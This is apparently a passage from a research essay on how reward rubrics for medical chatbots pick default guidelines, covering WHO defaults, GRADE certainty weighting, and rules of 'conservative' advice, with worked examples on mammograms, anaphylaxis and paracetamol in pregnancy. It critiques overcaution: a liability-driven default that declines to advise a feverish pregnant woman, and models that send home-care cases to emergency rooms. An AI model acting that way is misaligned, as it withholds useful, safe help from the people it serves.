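Most models were better at naming guidelines from the WHO, Britain and the United States than from other sources. Canada and Germany together supplied over 40% of the recommendations, but models named their guidelines less reliably. Four of the eight models never correctly named a guideline from the other international organisation, a European society for gut disorders. So being international doesn't explain the WHO's advantage, and its fame may well be part of the reason. Even so, no model named more than 60% of the guidelines from any source.

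Another language model scored the answers. It agreed substantially with human annotators about the titles, though less closely than about whether a model had identified the recommendation. The tested models are no longer the latest, and newer ones may do better. A model that fails to name a title may still have learned the advice, as the much higher scores for identifying recommendations suggest.

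Developers should write the WHO's recommendation and its year into the criterion instead of telling the automated grader to "apply WHO guidance" from memory. If the rubric also gives points for naming the source, it should include the correct title, or the grader may reward an invented one.

### Where a WHO default gives an answer

WHO guidance works best as a default when the recommendation is current, concerns the treatment itself rather than how to organise a service, and is the same for rich and poor countries. Guidance on infections and basic child health often meets these conditions, while guidance on screening ages, local services and prices often doesn't.

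| Question from a user whose country is unknown | What a WHO default provides |
|---|---|
| Which HIV drugs do adults usually start with? | A combination that includes dolutegravir |
| How long should my baby have only breast milk? (mother without HIV) | Six months |
| I have HIV and my virus is suppressed. Can I breastfeed? | Yes, as an option, with a small risk |
| I have HIV and my virus is not suppressed. Can I breastfeed? | No single answer, because it depends on the national programme |
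| I'm 43. When should I have a mammogram? | Advice for health services, but no personal answer |
| What will a contraceptive coil cost me? | Nothing |

A developer who has chosen the WHO as the default still has to decide what the reward should do for the last three questions. If the rubric writer fills the gap with whichever guideline they know best, that guideline becomes an undisclosed default in a reward labeled as WHO-based.

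## The recommendation with the best-graded evidence

A developer could also choose the default separately for each clinical question, treating the recommendation with the most certain evidence as correct. The default might then be an American guideline for one question and a European one for the next. This is appealing because good trials, rather than an institution's standing, would seem to settle each conflict.

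Developers could pick the best-supported recommendation for each question and give points for that one alone, or keep criteria from several guidelines and weight the points for each by the quality of its evidence. Either way, they need a common scale for grading evidence. GRADE is the obvious choice, since more than 100 organisations use it, including the WHO, according to an editorial in the *United European Gastroenterology Journal*.

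### How GRADE rates evidence

Guidance on GRADE built up over 20 years in many papers, some now out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduces a seven-part summary of the essentials, published in *The BMJ*.

A panel begins with a precise question. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) divides it into population, intervention, comparison and outcomes. For the woman who asked about mammograms, the population could be women aged 40 to 44 at average risk, the intervention a mammogram every two years, and the comparison no mammograms. The outcomes would include deaths from breast cancer and false alarms.

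The panel then rates the evidence for each outcome separately, so deaths and false alarms can get different ratings. *Facilitating healthcare decisions by assessing the certainty in the evidence* summarises the steps. Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't decide who gets the treatment, starts with a low one. The panel can lower the rating for any of five problems.

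| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Researchers lost track of many patients |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why |
| Indirectness | The patients or treatments differ from those in the question |
| Imprecision | Few patients died, so the range of plausible effects is wide |
| Publication bias | Researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished |

A panel can also raise the rating of observational evidence if the effect is large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of exaggerating it. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, 2025) allows an increase for large effects only when the studies are well conducted.

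The result is a certainty rating of high, moderate, low or very low. High means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and very low means the true effect is probably substantially different. The rating for two small randomised trials with many missing patients and a wide range of plausible effects might fall from high to low.

A treatment can work even if the evidence for it is rated low. In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid describe a 28-year-old woman who was hospitalized for pancreatitis nine times in a year. Her doctors tried ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, and the pancreatitis resolved. Kaul and Khurshid turned the case into a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is that ivacaftor is effective, with low certainty. When they asked three Gemini models to check the answers against the drug's official label, the models accepted "ineffective" as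 correct. The models chose the right answer once they also had the published case report. An automated grader that relies only on official documents could make the same mistake.

### From a rating to a recommendation

The panel judges the strength of its recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a recommendation should be strong when the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones, and conditional when the balance is less clear. If certainty is low, the recommendation should be conditional except in special circumstances.

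The labels "strong" and "conditional" show patients how much room there is to disagree. Under the definitions in a lung transplant guideline (*European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*), all or almost all informed people would follow a strong recommendation. Most would follow a conditional one, but a substantial number wouldn't.

Panels record their reasoning in GRADE's Evidence-to-Decision framework, a table with a judgement for each factor. Neumann, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework*, report on its use by 15 international panels. For mammograms at 43, the main factors would raise questions like these:

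| Factor | Question for the panel |
|---|---|
| Benefits | How many deaths would screening prevent? |
| Harms | How many women would have false alarms or unnecessary treatment? |
| Certainty | How far can the panel trust those numbers? |
| Values | How much do women mind a false alarm compared with a late diagnosis? |
| Cost | What else could the health service buy with the money? |
| Equity | Would poorer women get the same access? |
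| Acceptability | Would women and their doctors accept it? |
| Feasibility | Are there enough machines and radiologists? |

Guyatt treats the first four as primary considerations for an individual patient. Cost, equity, acceptability and feasibility are secondary and matter most when a panel is deciding for a whole population. This distinction helps a rubric writer who doesn't know the user's country. If the table shows that a panel rejected a test because it harms more people than it helps, that reason probably applies to the user, while a shortage of machines in the panel's country may not.

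GRADE also has a procedure for using another body's guideline, called ADOLOPMENT (from "adoption", "adaptation" and "development"). A panel looks for a guideline that answers its question, checks that the evidence review is sound, and adds any newer studies. It then completes the Evidence-to-Decision table again with local information on disease rates, patients' values, prices and staff. The panel adopts the original recommendation if the local judgements support it, and otherwise can change its strength or direction. If no suitable guideline exists, the panel writes a new recommendation.

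A rubric writer can check and update the evidence in this way without knowing where the user lives. But they have no local information to put in the table, so they can't tell whether the recommendation should change.

### Opposite recommendations from the same evidence

A GRADE certainty rating applies to the evidence for a comparison, such as mammograms versus no mammograms. If two panels ask the same question and use the same studies but make opposite recommendations, the evidence for both will normally have the same rating, so the ratings won't help a developer choose between them.

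Ratings can differ when panels set different standards for a worthwhile benefit. Under Core GRADE, a panel chooses the smallest benefit that patients would consider important, then rates its certainty that the true effect lies above or below that threshold. If trials suggest that a treatment prevents 10 deaths per 1,000 people, with a plausible range of 4 to 16, and the evidence has no other weaknesses, the rating would depend on the threshold the panel chose.

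| Panel's threshold | Conclusion | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 deaths per 1,000 | The benefit is important | High, because the whole range is above 3 |
| 8 deaths per 1,000 | The benefit is probably important | Moderate, because part of the range is below 8 |
| 20 deaths per 1,000 | The benefit is too small | High, because the whole range is below 20 |

The panels with thresholds of 3 and 20 can both claim high certainty for opposite recommendations. The panel with a threshold of 8 gets the lowest rating, although its standard may be the most sensible. Choosing the best-graded recommendation would exclude that panel but not decide between the other two.

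Different disease rates can also lead to opposite recommendations with the same certainty rating. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Core GRADE 5* that differences in baseline risk seldom change a treatment's relative effect. A panel in a country where a disease is common and a panel in a country where it is rare could therefore rely on the same trials without lowering the certainty rating, but only the first might recommend the treatment.

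The certainty of the evidence can also change with the patients. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of antibody treatments for COVID-19. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that these reduced deaths, so the WHO recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests suggested that the antibodies no longer worked well. The WHO panel decided that the old trials were now only very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the treatments. A reward that stored the original rating without a date or a population would have kept training models to recommend the antibodies.

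Evidence ratings can do little to settle disagreements between guidelines, as the recommendations on mammograms show. The European panel advises against screening at 40–44 and rates the evidence as moderate. The USPSTF recommends screening from 40 with a grade B, which in its grading system requires at least moderate certainty that screening does more good than harm.

These ratings are similar, but GRADE's describes certainty about the estimated effects, while the USPSTF's describes certainty about the net benefit, the balance of benefits and harms. Neither panel made an obvious error, and a better rating of the same trials wouldn't settle how much an earlier diagnosis is worth.

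The best-graded recommendation is a more useful default when guidelines differ because of the research behind them. If one country's guideline predates a large trial and another's includes it, the newer recommendation may well rest on more certain evidence, which is a good reason to prefer it everywhere. This approach can't help with a dog bite, which doctors in Delhi and Manchester can treat differently even when they agree on how well rabies vaccine works.

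### Proposals to build grades into rewards

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) want to bring evidence ratings into training. They object that HealthBench relies more on expert opinion than on high-grade evidence, which could build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the scores. They are particularly concerned about poorer countries, where the criteria may not match local guidelines and neglected tropical diseases get little coverage.

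The roadmap would tie rewards to version-controlled guidelines, so developers can trace each criterion to a particular edition. The guidelines would include systematic reviews and GRADE ratings, and criteria with better evidence would count for more. "Contextual override logic" would adjust the scoring to the setting, for example by replacing the American age for a first mammogram with the English one if the user lives in Leeds.

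This kind of override works only when the setting is known. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed system for coordinating care, weighs evidence against local policy and resources before turning it into tasks in a patient's electronic record. It serves a known health system, but a chatbot may have no information about the user's. In that case, no override applies and the evidence weights determine the score.

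Those weights could work against some of the people Mutisya and colleagues want to help. Diseases that mainly affect poor countries have often received less research funding, so fewer good trials may have tested their treatments. If the certainty of the evidence determines the points, correct advice about a neglected disease could earn fewer points than equally important advice about heart disease. This may not matter much within a single question, because HealthBench divides the points earned by the points available. But criteria about a neglected disease will count for less of the score when they share a rubric with criteria about better-studied matters.

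*GAPS* has already automated part of the process. Its team, from a Beijing hospital and Ant Group, built an agent that imitates a GRADE review. The agent breaks each question down into population, intervention, comparison and outcomes. It searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, randomised trials and observational studies, and broadens the search if it finds too little. It then summarises the evidence, notes its certainty and limitations, and writes criteria for good and bad answers.

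The first version of *GAPS* contains 92 questions and 1,691 criteria on lung cancer. All the material comes from one guideline by the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, and from references traced back three steps from it. The benchmark therefore has an American default, although a Chinese hospital built it, and it includes a Chinese guideline only if those references lead to one. If the two countries prefer different first-line drugs, an answer that follows Chinese practice could lose points as "suboptimal", the *GAPS* label for an inferior but plausible treatment.

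Searching guidelines first also blurs GRADE's distinction between evidence and recommendations. A guideline includes a panel's decisions about values and cost, so an agent that treats it as the best kind of evidence will present those decisions as research findings.

Another approach is to record the evidence without letting it affect the points. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Med Evidence Bench, which has 1,536 questions and 6,411 criteria in Chinese. Every criterion that makes a medical claim links to the supporting passage in a particular version of a source. Physicians weight the criteria by clinical importance.

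These links make a default easier to find, though they don't choose one. A critic can follow "starts at 40" to an American document, and a developer can update the criterion when the document changes. Before physicians accept a rubric, an automated check flags criteria with insufficient evidence and those whose evidence doesn't apply to the patient. A similar check could catch a rubric writer who uses the WHO's advice on screening programmes as personal advice to a 43-year-old.

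All ten models answered at least 311 of the benchmark's 319 questions about guideline recommendations correctly, but they earned only 18% to 45% of the points on cases that gave them a real laboratory report without stating the clinical problem. They averaged 16.5% on criteria that required them to state the relevant rule and name a source. Physicians often disagreed about whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, so a reward for applying it properly would be very noisy.

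Developers who want GRADE ratings for thousands of criteria may turn to software. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI search service for doctors, has launched a feature based on GRADE that instantly calculates the certainty of evidence. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that helps panels update guidelines, and tests whether its ratings agree with those of NICE. Agreement would show that the system can reproduce a British panel's judgements, but not that its ratings suit patients elsewhere, especially where indirectness matters. Even a perfect certainty rating leaves out the values and local conditions that go into a recommendation.

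### What the HealthBench Professional audit found

Kaul and Khurshid's audit in *Position* matched most of HealthBench Professional's clinical criteria to guidelines, which shows how far developers could link existing rubrics to their sources. The full count covers 1,135 criteria from 525 conversations that medical professionals started.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
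| The document doesn't cover it | 67 |
| The document contradicts it | 28 |
| The document notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| The criterion isn't clinical, for example because it concerns formatting | 150 |

Guidelines support 89% of the clinical criteria, or 86% after allowing for errors, so linking criteria to guidelines would be practical for most of the benchmark. But the categories don't record the guideline's country or the certainty of its evidence. A criterion counts as supported even if the passage rests on very low certainty evidence.

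Kaul and Khurshid see the high figure as a problem. Large studies estimate that doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time. Some of the gap is probably due to doctors being out of date, but some may be due to sensible adjustments for individual patients. Doctors who write criteria may leave those adjustments out and defer to official documents.

Kaul and Khurshid would rather train models on what happened to patients after treatment. They give an example from heart disease, where many researchers think a blood test for apolipoprotein B measures risk better than the usual LDL cholesterol test. The usual test is cheaper, and many statin trials used it to measure results. A reward based on the amount of trial evidence could therefore favour the older test long after a better one became available. Data on outcomes might correct this sooner, but they also come from particular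 health systems and may not apply to a user whose country is unknown.

### Weighting points by certainty

Evidence-weighted scoring changes HealthBench's formula by multiplying the points for each criterion, *w<sub>j</sub>*, by a certainty weight, *c<sub>j</sub>*:

$$S = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j c_j}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 1.0 for high certainty, 0.7 for moderate, 0.3 for low and 0.1 for very low. A criterion worth 3 points at high certainty keeps all 3, while one worth 10 points at very low certainty drops to 1. The minor but well-studied criterion then counts three times as much as the important one.

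That could be sensible if the 10 points were for an unproven herbal remedy, but it seems much less sensible for adrenaline. Adrenaline is the standard first treatment for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can kill within minutes. No randomised trial has compared it with a placebo during anaphylaxis, because withholding it would be unethical, so its evidence starts with a rating of low. A panel could lower the rating to very low because of weaknesses in the studies or, less probably, raise it because the effect seems large.

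Suppose a parent writes that they have an adrenaline auto-injector and that their child has eaten peanuts, has itchy hives and is struggling to breathe. Answer A tells them to use the injector immediately and call an ambulance. Answer B suggests an antihistamine for the itching and doesn't mention adrenaline. Assume the evidence that antihistamines relieve itching has high certainty and the evidence for adrenaline has very low certainty.

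| Criterion | Original points | Weighted points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to use the auto-injector now | +10 | +1 | Met | Not met |
| Says that an antihistamine can relieve itching | +3 | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Original score | | | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Weighted score | | | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The weighting reverses the ranking. In a GRPO group with four answers of each kind, every answer that recommends adrenaline would get an advantage of −0.94, so training would make the model less likely to recommend the treatment that could save the child.

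The scores depend on how a panel rates the evidence for adrenaline, even though the child needs it just as much whatever the rating. If the panel rates the evidence as low certainty, both answers score 0.5 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If the panel rates it as moderate, Answer A scores higher, 0.7 to 0.3.

The formula goes wrong because certainty and importance are different things. Very low certainty means that the studies give a poor estimate of a treatment's effect, which may still be large. It doesn't mean that the treatment has a 10% chance of working. Doctors also have other reasons to use adrenaline, including its effects on the airways and blood vessels.

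A penalty for dangerous advice would help only if the weighting didn't shrink it too. Suppose Answer B also tells the parent to wait to see whether the antihistamine works before using adrenaline, and the rubric deducts 8 points for this. If the deduction has a weight of 0.1, Answer B still scores 0.55, more than double Answer A's 0.25. With the full deduction, Answer B scores −1.25.

*GAPS* and Med Evidence Bench have stricter safety rules. In *GAPS*, a critical error fails the answer, and in Med Evidence Bench it removes all the points for the question. But the negative criteria in *GAPS* describe what an answer shouldn't contain. The original Answer B leaves out adrenaline but contains nothing false, so the *GAPS* rule might not apply to it unless someone writes a criterion for the omission.

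### Using strength instead, or only excluding weak criteria

Supporters of evidence-based rewards could reply that the weights should come from the strength of the recommendation. GRADE allows strong recommendations for treatments like adrenaline even when confidence in the evidence is low. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* generally discourages them but lists five exceptions. One is when a treatment may prevent death in a life-threatening situation and its side effects are not prohibitive. The panel would then have little to regret if later research showed that the recommendation was wrong.

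*Paradigmatic situations in which a strong recommendation may be warranted*, an extract from GRADE guidance published in 2013, gives the example of a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin and is bleeding inside the skull. A panel can strongly recommend plasma or vitamin K for this patient even if the evidence is weak. It can do the same for adrenaline in anaphylaxis.

With weights of 1.0 for strong recommendations and 0.5 for conditional ones, adrenaline keeps its 10 points. If antihistamines have a conditional recommendation, their 3 points become 1.5. Answer A then scores 0.87 and Answer B 0.13, which is a much safer result.

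The strength of a recommendation depends more on the panel and its setting than the certainty of the evidence does, because strength can also reflect costs, feasibility and local views about which risks are worth taking. Panels also have different reasons for making strong recommendations when certainty is low. *Therapeutic management of axial spondyloarthritis*, a Spanish guideline on a form of spinal arthritis, allowed them when they reflected widely accepted standards of care. That may be reasonable for doctors in Spain, but in a reward for users everywhere it could give one country's customs full weight.

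For the mammogram question, weighting recommendations by strength would probably favour the American answer. If a developer treats the USPSTF's grade B as strong, "starts at 40" keeps its 6 points while the European "starts at 45" drops to 3. The American answer would score higher because its panel was more confident about how to balance benefits and harms, but the panels disagree about that balance.

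A conditional recommendation may also call for a different criterion instead of fewer points. Giving half the points for the panel's preferred option would still train the model to recommend it to everyone. Since a substantial number of informed people would decline that option, the rubric could reward an answer for explaining the choice and asking what matters to the user.

Another reply is to use grades only to exclude poorly supported criteria and leave the physicians' points unchanged. The rule has to consider the strength of a recommendation as well as the certainty of its evidence, because excluding everything with very low certainty could remove adrenaline. A developer could send a criterion for review if the certainty is low or very low and no responsible panel has given a good reason for a strong recommendation. This would keep adrenaline, but a criterion that recommends bitter leaf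 for malaria would need much better evidence before it could count.

People should make the final decision about which criteria to exclude. In HealthBench Professional, 104 clinical criteria lacked guideline support, but some of them may be good advice for situations that guidelines don't cover. *Position* describes an 87-year-old woman with heart disease whose ankles were swollen. Her physician realised that one of her drugs was causing the swelling, replaced it, and reduced the dose of a second drug she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, which explicitly followed guidelines, recommended increasing the second drug's dose. An automatic filter that required a supporting guideline passage could delete the criterion that rewards a model for noticing that a drug is causing the swelling.

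This kind of filter is the safest use of grades, but it wouldn't remove either mammogram criterion, because both panels had at least moderate certainty. To choose between 40 and 45, the developer needs a rule that compares the panels' recommendations as well as their evidence.

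## The most conservative recommendation

A developer who doesn't know where the user lives and can't separate two recommendations by their evidence could choose the more conservative one, since caution seems hard to criticise. But "conservative" has at least five meanings in medicine, and which guideline is more conservative often depends on the meaning used.

### Five rules with one name

| Rule | Recommendation it selects | First mammogram for the 43-year-old |
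|---|---|---|
| Intervene least | The one with the fewest tests, drugs and procedures | At 50 or later |
| Escalate soonest | The one that gets the user to a test or a clinician earliest | Now |
| Avoid the worst outcome | The one that makes the worst outcome least likely | Now, then every year, if the worst outcome is dying of breast cancer |
| Keep to established practice | The one closest to what most doctors already do, unless strong evidence supports a change | Depends on which country's doctors |
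| Minimise liability | The one least likely to get the adviser sued or blamed | Probably now |

In medicine, "conservative" usually means intervening least. Conservative treatment for a bad knee, for example, means exercise and painkillers instead of surgery. By this definition, the English mammogram schedule is more conservative than the American and European ones.

A rule about the worst outcome has to compare probabilities. A woman can die of breast cancer whichever schedule she follows, so comparing only the worst thing that could happen under each schedule produces a tie. (Minimising the worst loss is a different rule, because it compares users in different health systems.)

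Established practice varies by country and changes over time. From 2009 to 2024, the USPSTF recommended routine screening starting at age 50 (Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues, 2024, *Modeling Study*), so until recently this rule would have favoured 50 in the United States as well.

Liability favours screening because the harm from a missed cancer is easier to trace than the harm from unnecessary treatment. If an earlier mammogram would have caught a woman's cancer, she can blame the advice to wait. But a woman who has surgery for a cancer that would never have harmed her usually doesn't find out that the surgery was unnecessary, so she has no reason to sue.

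Both sides of the American dispute over mammograms can call their advice cautious. In *New guidance from ACP* (2026), the American College of Physicians warns that for women in their forties, harms such as overdiagnosis may outweigh uncertain benefits. The American College of Radiology's reply, *New ACP Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines Are a Step Backward* (2026), calls for yearly mammograms from age 40 to prevent deaths and points out that the risks of screening are not lethal. Radiologists have a stake in the answer because they read mammograms for a living, but they are right that death is the worse outcome.

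### What an earlier start adds

Trentham-Dietz and colleagues used six computer models of breast cancer to compare, for the USPSTF, screening every two years from 40 to 74 with screening every two years from 50 to 74. An older patient leaflet, the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Breast Cancer Screening for Women Not at Increased Risk* (2020), gives figures for seven years of screening in a woman's forties.

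| Per 1,000 women | US models: starting at 40 instead of 50, lifetime effect | Canadian leaflet: screening at 40–49, over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths averted | 1.3 (range 0.9–3.2) | About 0.6 |
| False alarms | 503 | 294 |
| Biopsies that find no cancer | 65 | 43 |
| Overdiagnosed cancers | 2 (range 0–4) | 3 |

The columns are not directly comparable, partly because the American figure counts every false alarm, while the Canadian one counts women who had at least one. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Evidence to Decision Framework* (2024) allows a closer comparison because it reports a Canadian model of the same change in starting age. The model estimates 0.52 deaths averted per 1,000 women, less than half the American estimate.

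The studies behind such estimates have also produced different results. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's *Breast Cancer Update Draft Recommendations* (2024) cites trials suggesting that screening women in their forties prevents 0.27 deaths per 1,000 over ten years, and one group of observational studies suggesting 0.94. The task force proposed offering mammograms to women in this age group who want them after learning about the benefits and harms, rather than screening the whole group systematically.

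On the American figures, each extra death averted comes with about 390 false alarms, 50 needless biopsies and one or two overdiagnosed cancers. A woman could reasonably accept or refuse that trade. The rules of intervening least and avoiding the worst outcome each depend on only one side of it. They are therefore easy to apply, but their recommendations would stay the same if the number of deaths averted doubled or halved.

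### Paracetamol for a fever in pregnancy

Suppose a woman who is five months pregnant writes that she has a temperature of 38.6°C and asks whether she can take paracetamol, sold in the United States as Tylenol.

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it was starting to change the drug's label to warn of a possible link with autism and ADHD. President Trump told pregnant women not to take it. A month later, his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the evidence did not show that Tylenol definitively causes autism but still advised caution, according to *Study Finds Tylenol in Pregnancy Not Tied to Autism* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. In April 2026, the FDA would not comment on the status of the label change.

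Within days of the September announcement, the British and European drug regulators said that pregnant women could still use paracetamol. American specialists also disagreed with their government. In June 2026 the Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine recommended paracetamol as the "first-line" treatment for pain and fever in pregnancy (The Highland County Press' *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy*). So a rubric writer who knew that the woman lives in Ohio still wouldn't know which American advice to follow.

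The research has moved strongly against a link. HealthDay's *No Link Between Acetaminophen and Autism, ADHD, Evidence Review Concludes* (2026) describes a review of 43 studies, including comparisons of siblings whose mother took the drug during only one of the pregnancies. These comparisons covered nearly 263,000 children assessed for autism and found no added risk. They are particularly useful because siblings share a mother and many of their genes. *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again* (Cunningham, 2026) reports another sibling study with the same result.

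A Danish study of more than 1.5 million children also found no link after adjusting for other risks. It counted only about 2% of the children as exposed, far below the share of pregnant women who usually report taking paracetamol, so some of the "unexposed" children probably were exposed, which would make a real effect harder to detect. A 2025 review of 46 studies did suggest a possible link, but even its researchers advised pregnant women to keep using the drug when they needed it, at the lowest dose and for the shortest time possible.

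Avoiding paracetamol also has risks. High fever early in pregnancy is associated with some birth defects, and taking ibuprofen instead in the second half of pregnancy can harm the baby's kidneys.

Intervening least would mean taking nothing and waiting for the fever to pass. Escalating soonest would mean calling her doctor or midwife today, which is sensible anyway because she may have an infection that needs treatment. Established practice is to take paracetamol. A developer who wanted to minimise liability might have the model mention the FDA's warning and decline to advise, leaving her with the fever. The worst-outcome rule's recommendation depends on whether the developer worries more about a disputed effect on the child's development or an untreated illness.

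The best-supported answer is that she can take paracetamol and should contact her doctor or midwife about the fever. A reward for "the most conservative advice" could easily train a model to tell her to avoid the drug.

### A headache and the price of an emergency room

For a headache, caution usually means going to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, set out how the decision depends on the cost of each mistake. If *p* is the probability of an emergency, the model should send the user to an emergency room when

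$$p > \frac{C_{\text{needless}}}{C_{\text{needless}} + C_{\text{missed}}}$$

where *C*<sub>needless</sub> is the cost of an unnecessary visit and *C*<sub>missed</sub> is the cost of missing an emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless visit, the threshold is one in eleven, or 9%.

Suppose a man has had an unusually bad headache since yesterday, with a 5% chance that the cause is dangerous. The harm scores in this example are invented. A missed emergency scores 100 in any country. A needless visit scores 1 where emergency care is free and he loses an afternoon, but 20 where he would have to borrow a month's wages to pay for a scan.

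| | Free emergency care | A month's wages |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless visit | 1 | 20 |
| Threshold for going | 1% | 17% |
| Advice at 5% | Go now | See a local doctor soon, and go if warning signs appear |

The advice differs between the two countries because a mistaken visit does the man much more harm in one of them, not because his life is worth less in either. If his nearest hospital has no scanner, a visit may also help him less, which further raises the threshold for recommending one.

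A model can often avoid the conflict by asking about warning signs. If the headache came on within seconds, or he has a stiff neck or a weak arm, the probability may rise above 17%, and he should go to the emergency room wherever he lives. If the headache is mild and feels like many he has had, the probability may fall below 1%, and he doesn't need an emergency visit in either country. In Wong's triage experiment, emergency-room advice for the same symptoms varied by language, so if a rubric rewards "appropriate caution" without a threshold, the model would apply whatever national habits it has already learned.

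### Why choose caution at all

Supporters of a cautious default can appeal to the medical principle of doing no harm. If a model recommends a drug and the user has a bad reaction, the advice helped cause it, whereas if the model omits the drug, the disease is to blame for any harm that follows. On this view, harm from acting is worse than equal harm from not acting, so the reward should favour the answer that recommends less intervention.

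This premise supports the recommendation that intervenes least, but it counts against the one that escalates care soonest, which many people also call cautious. It also suits a chatbot poorly, because someone who asks whether to take paracetamol will act on "no" as much as on "yes". Advice to do nothing can kill someone, such as a man bitten by a dog in Delhi who is told he doesn't need a vaccine.

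The model can't see who is asking, which is a better reason for caution. The user may be pregnant or have failing kidneys, and a doctor would check before recommending a drug. This justifies warnings for people who shouldn't follow the usual advice, but not giving everyone the advice meant for the most vulnerable user, because people are vulnerable to different things. A cautious referral protects someone who tends to ignore symptoms, but it can harm someone who can't afford the visit.

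Warnings can also make an answer hard to use. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice about when to seek care, cites a 2006 survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy. Giving these adults ten precautions and no clear next step may not make them any safer.

Caution is neutral between countries in clear emergencies. Doctors everywhere would send a man with crushing chest pain to hospital if they could, so a rubric can require it without favouring any country's guideline. Supporters might argue that caution is also neutral in cases such as mammograms, where a developer needs a default, because panels in London and Washington both want to prevent serious harm. But the panels disagree about the age at which screening should start, so their shared aim doesn't settle the default.

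### When every option carries a risk

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about a similar rule in environmental policy, the precautionary principle. Its strong form forbids any action that could cause serious harm until that action is proven safe.

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who wrote about organ donation defaults, objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that this rule, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries some risk of serious harm. People don't notice this because they apply the rule only to the risks they are thinking about. The woman with a fever can't prove that either taking paracetamol or leaving the fever untreated is completely safe, so the strong rule forbids both.

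Defenders reply with narrower rules. The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment holds only that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits worst-case reasoning to choices where the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, the other options could end in disaster, and the decision-maker gives up little that matters by choosing the cautious option.

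A dog bite meets these conditions well when the country is unknown. The model may have little information about whether dogs there carry rabies, untreated rabies is almost always fatal, and a few unnecessary injections are a minor burden. Vaccination is therefore a good cautious default, although an adviser who wanted to intervene as little as possible would not recommend it. The mammogram question doesn't meet the conditions, because researchers have estimated the probabilities, however roughly, and both waiting until 50 and starting at 40 can end badly.

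Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), adds a consistency test, which is that a rule must not forbid the precaution it is used to justify. Suppose a developer's rule is to avoid anything with a plausible link to harm in the child. That rule forbids paracetamol, but it also forbids leaving the fever untreated, so it can't justify telling the woman to avoid the drug. Steel also prefers the effective precaution with the fewest side effects. For the man with a headache, that might mean checking for warning signs before sending him to hospital.

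These versions avoid Sunstein's objection because they apply to fewer cases. A developer can use them to choose a default for the dog bite but still needs another rule for mammograms.

### How cautious medical models are

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 cases written by clinicians (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They collected 960 answers by varying details such as the patient's race, barriers to care, and whether relatives had played down the symptoms. Yamin and colleagues reused the cases with other models.

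*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems, with 150 answers from each. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the NHS's online symptom checker.

| Models | Urgency too low | Urgency too high |
|---|---|---|
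| ChatGPT Health | 52% of emergencies | 65% of cases suitable for home care |
| Other models on the same cases | 0–6% of emergencies | 12–28% of non-emergencies sent to an emergency room |
| ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, breathing problems | 8–22% of high-risk cases | 5–7% of all answers |
| ChatGPT and Gemini, compared with the NHS checker | None of 5 emergencies | One kidney infection |

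ChatGPT Health erred in both directions. It told some patients whose breathing was failing or who had a dangerous complication of diabetes to get medical care within a day or two, and it told many people who could have stayed at home to seek care. A general instruction to be more cautious might reduce missed emergencies but would probably increase needless visits.

The 52% figure is uncertain because it comes from 64 answers covering only four emergencies, each presented in 16 versions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also argues that part of the failure comes from the test's format. The other studies had small samples too, and every study used written cases instead of real patients.

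Yamin and colleagues tried to find out whether models miss emergencies because they don't recognise them or because they set the threshold too high. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for its recommendation, then worked out the cost ratio that best explained its choices. Given one emergency and one non-emergency, the models assigned the emergency the higher probability 95–99% of the time. Most of the difference between models therefore seemed to come from their thresholds.

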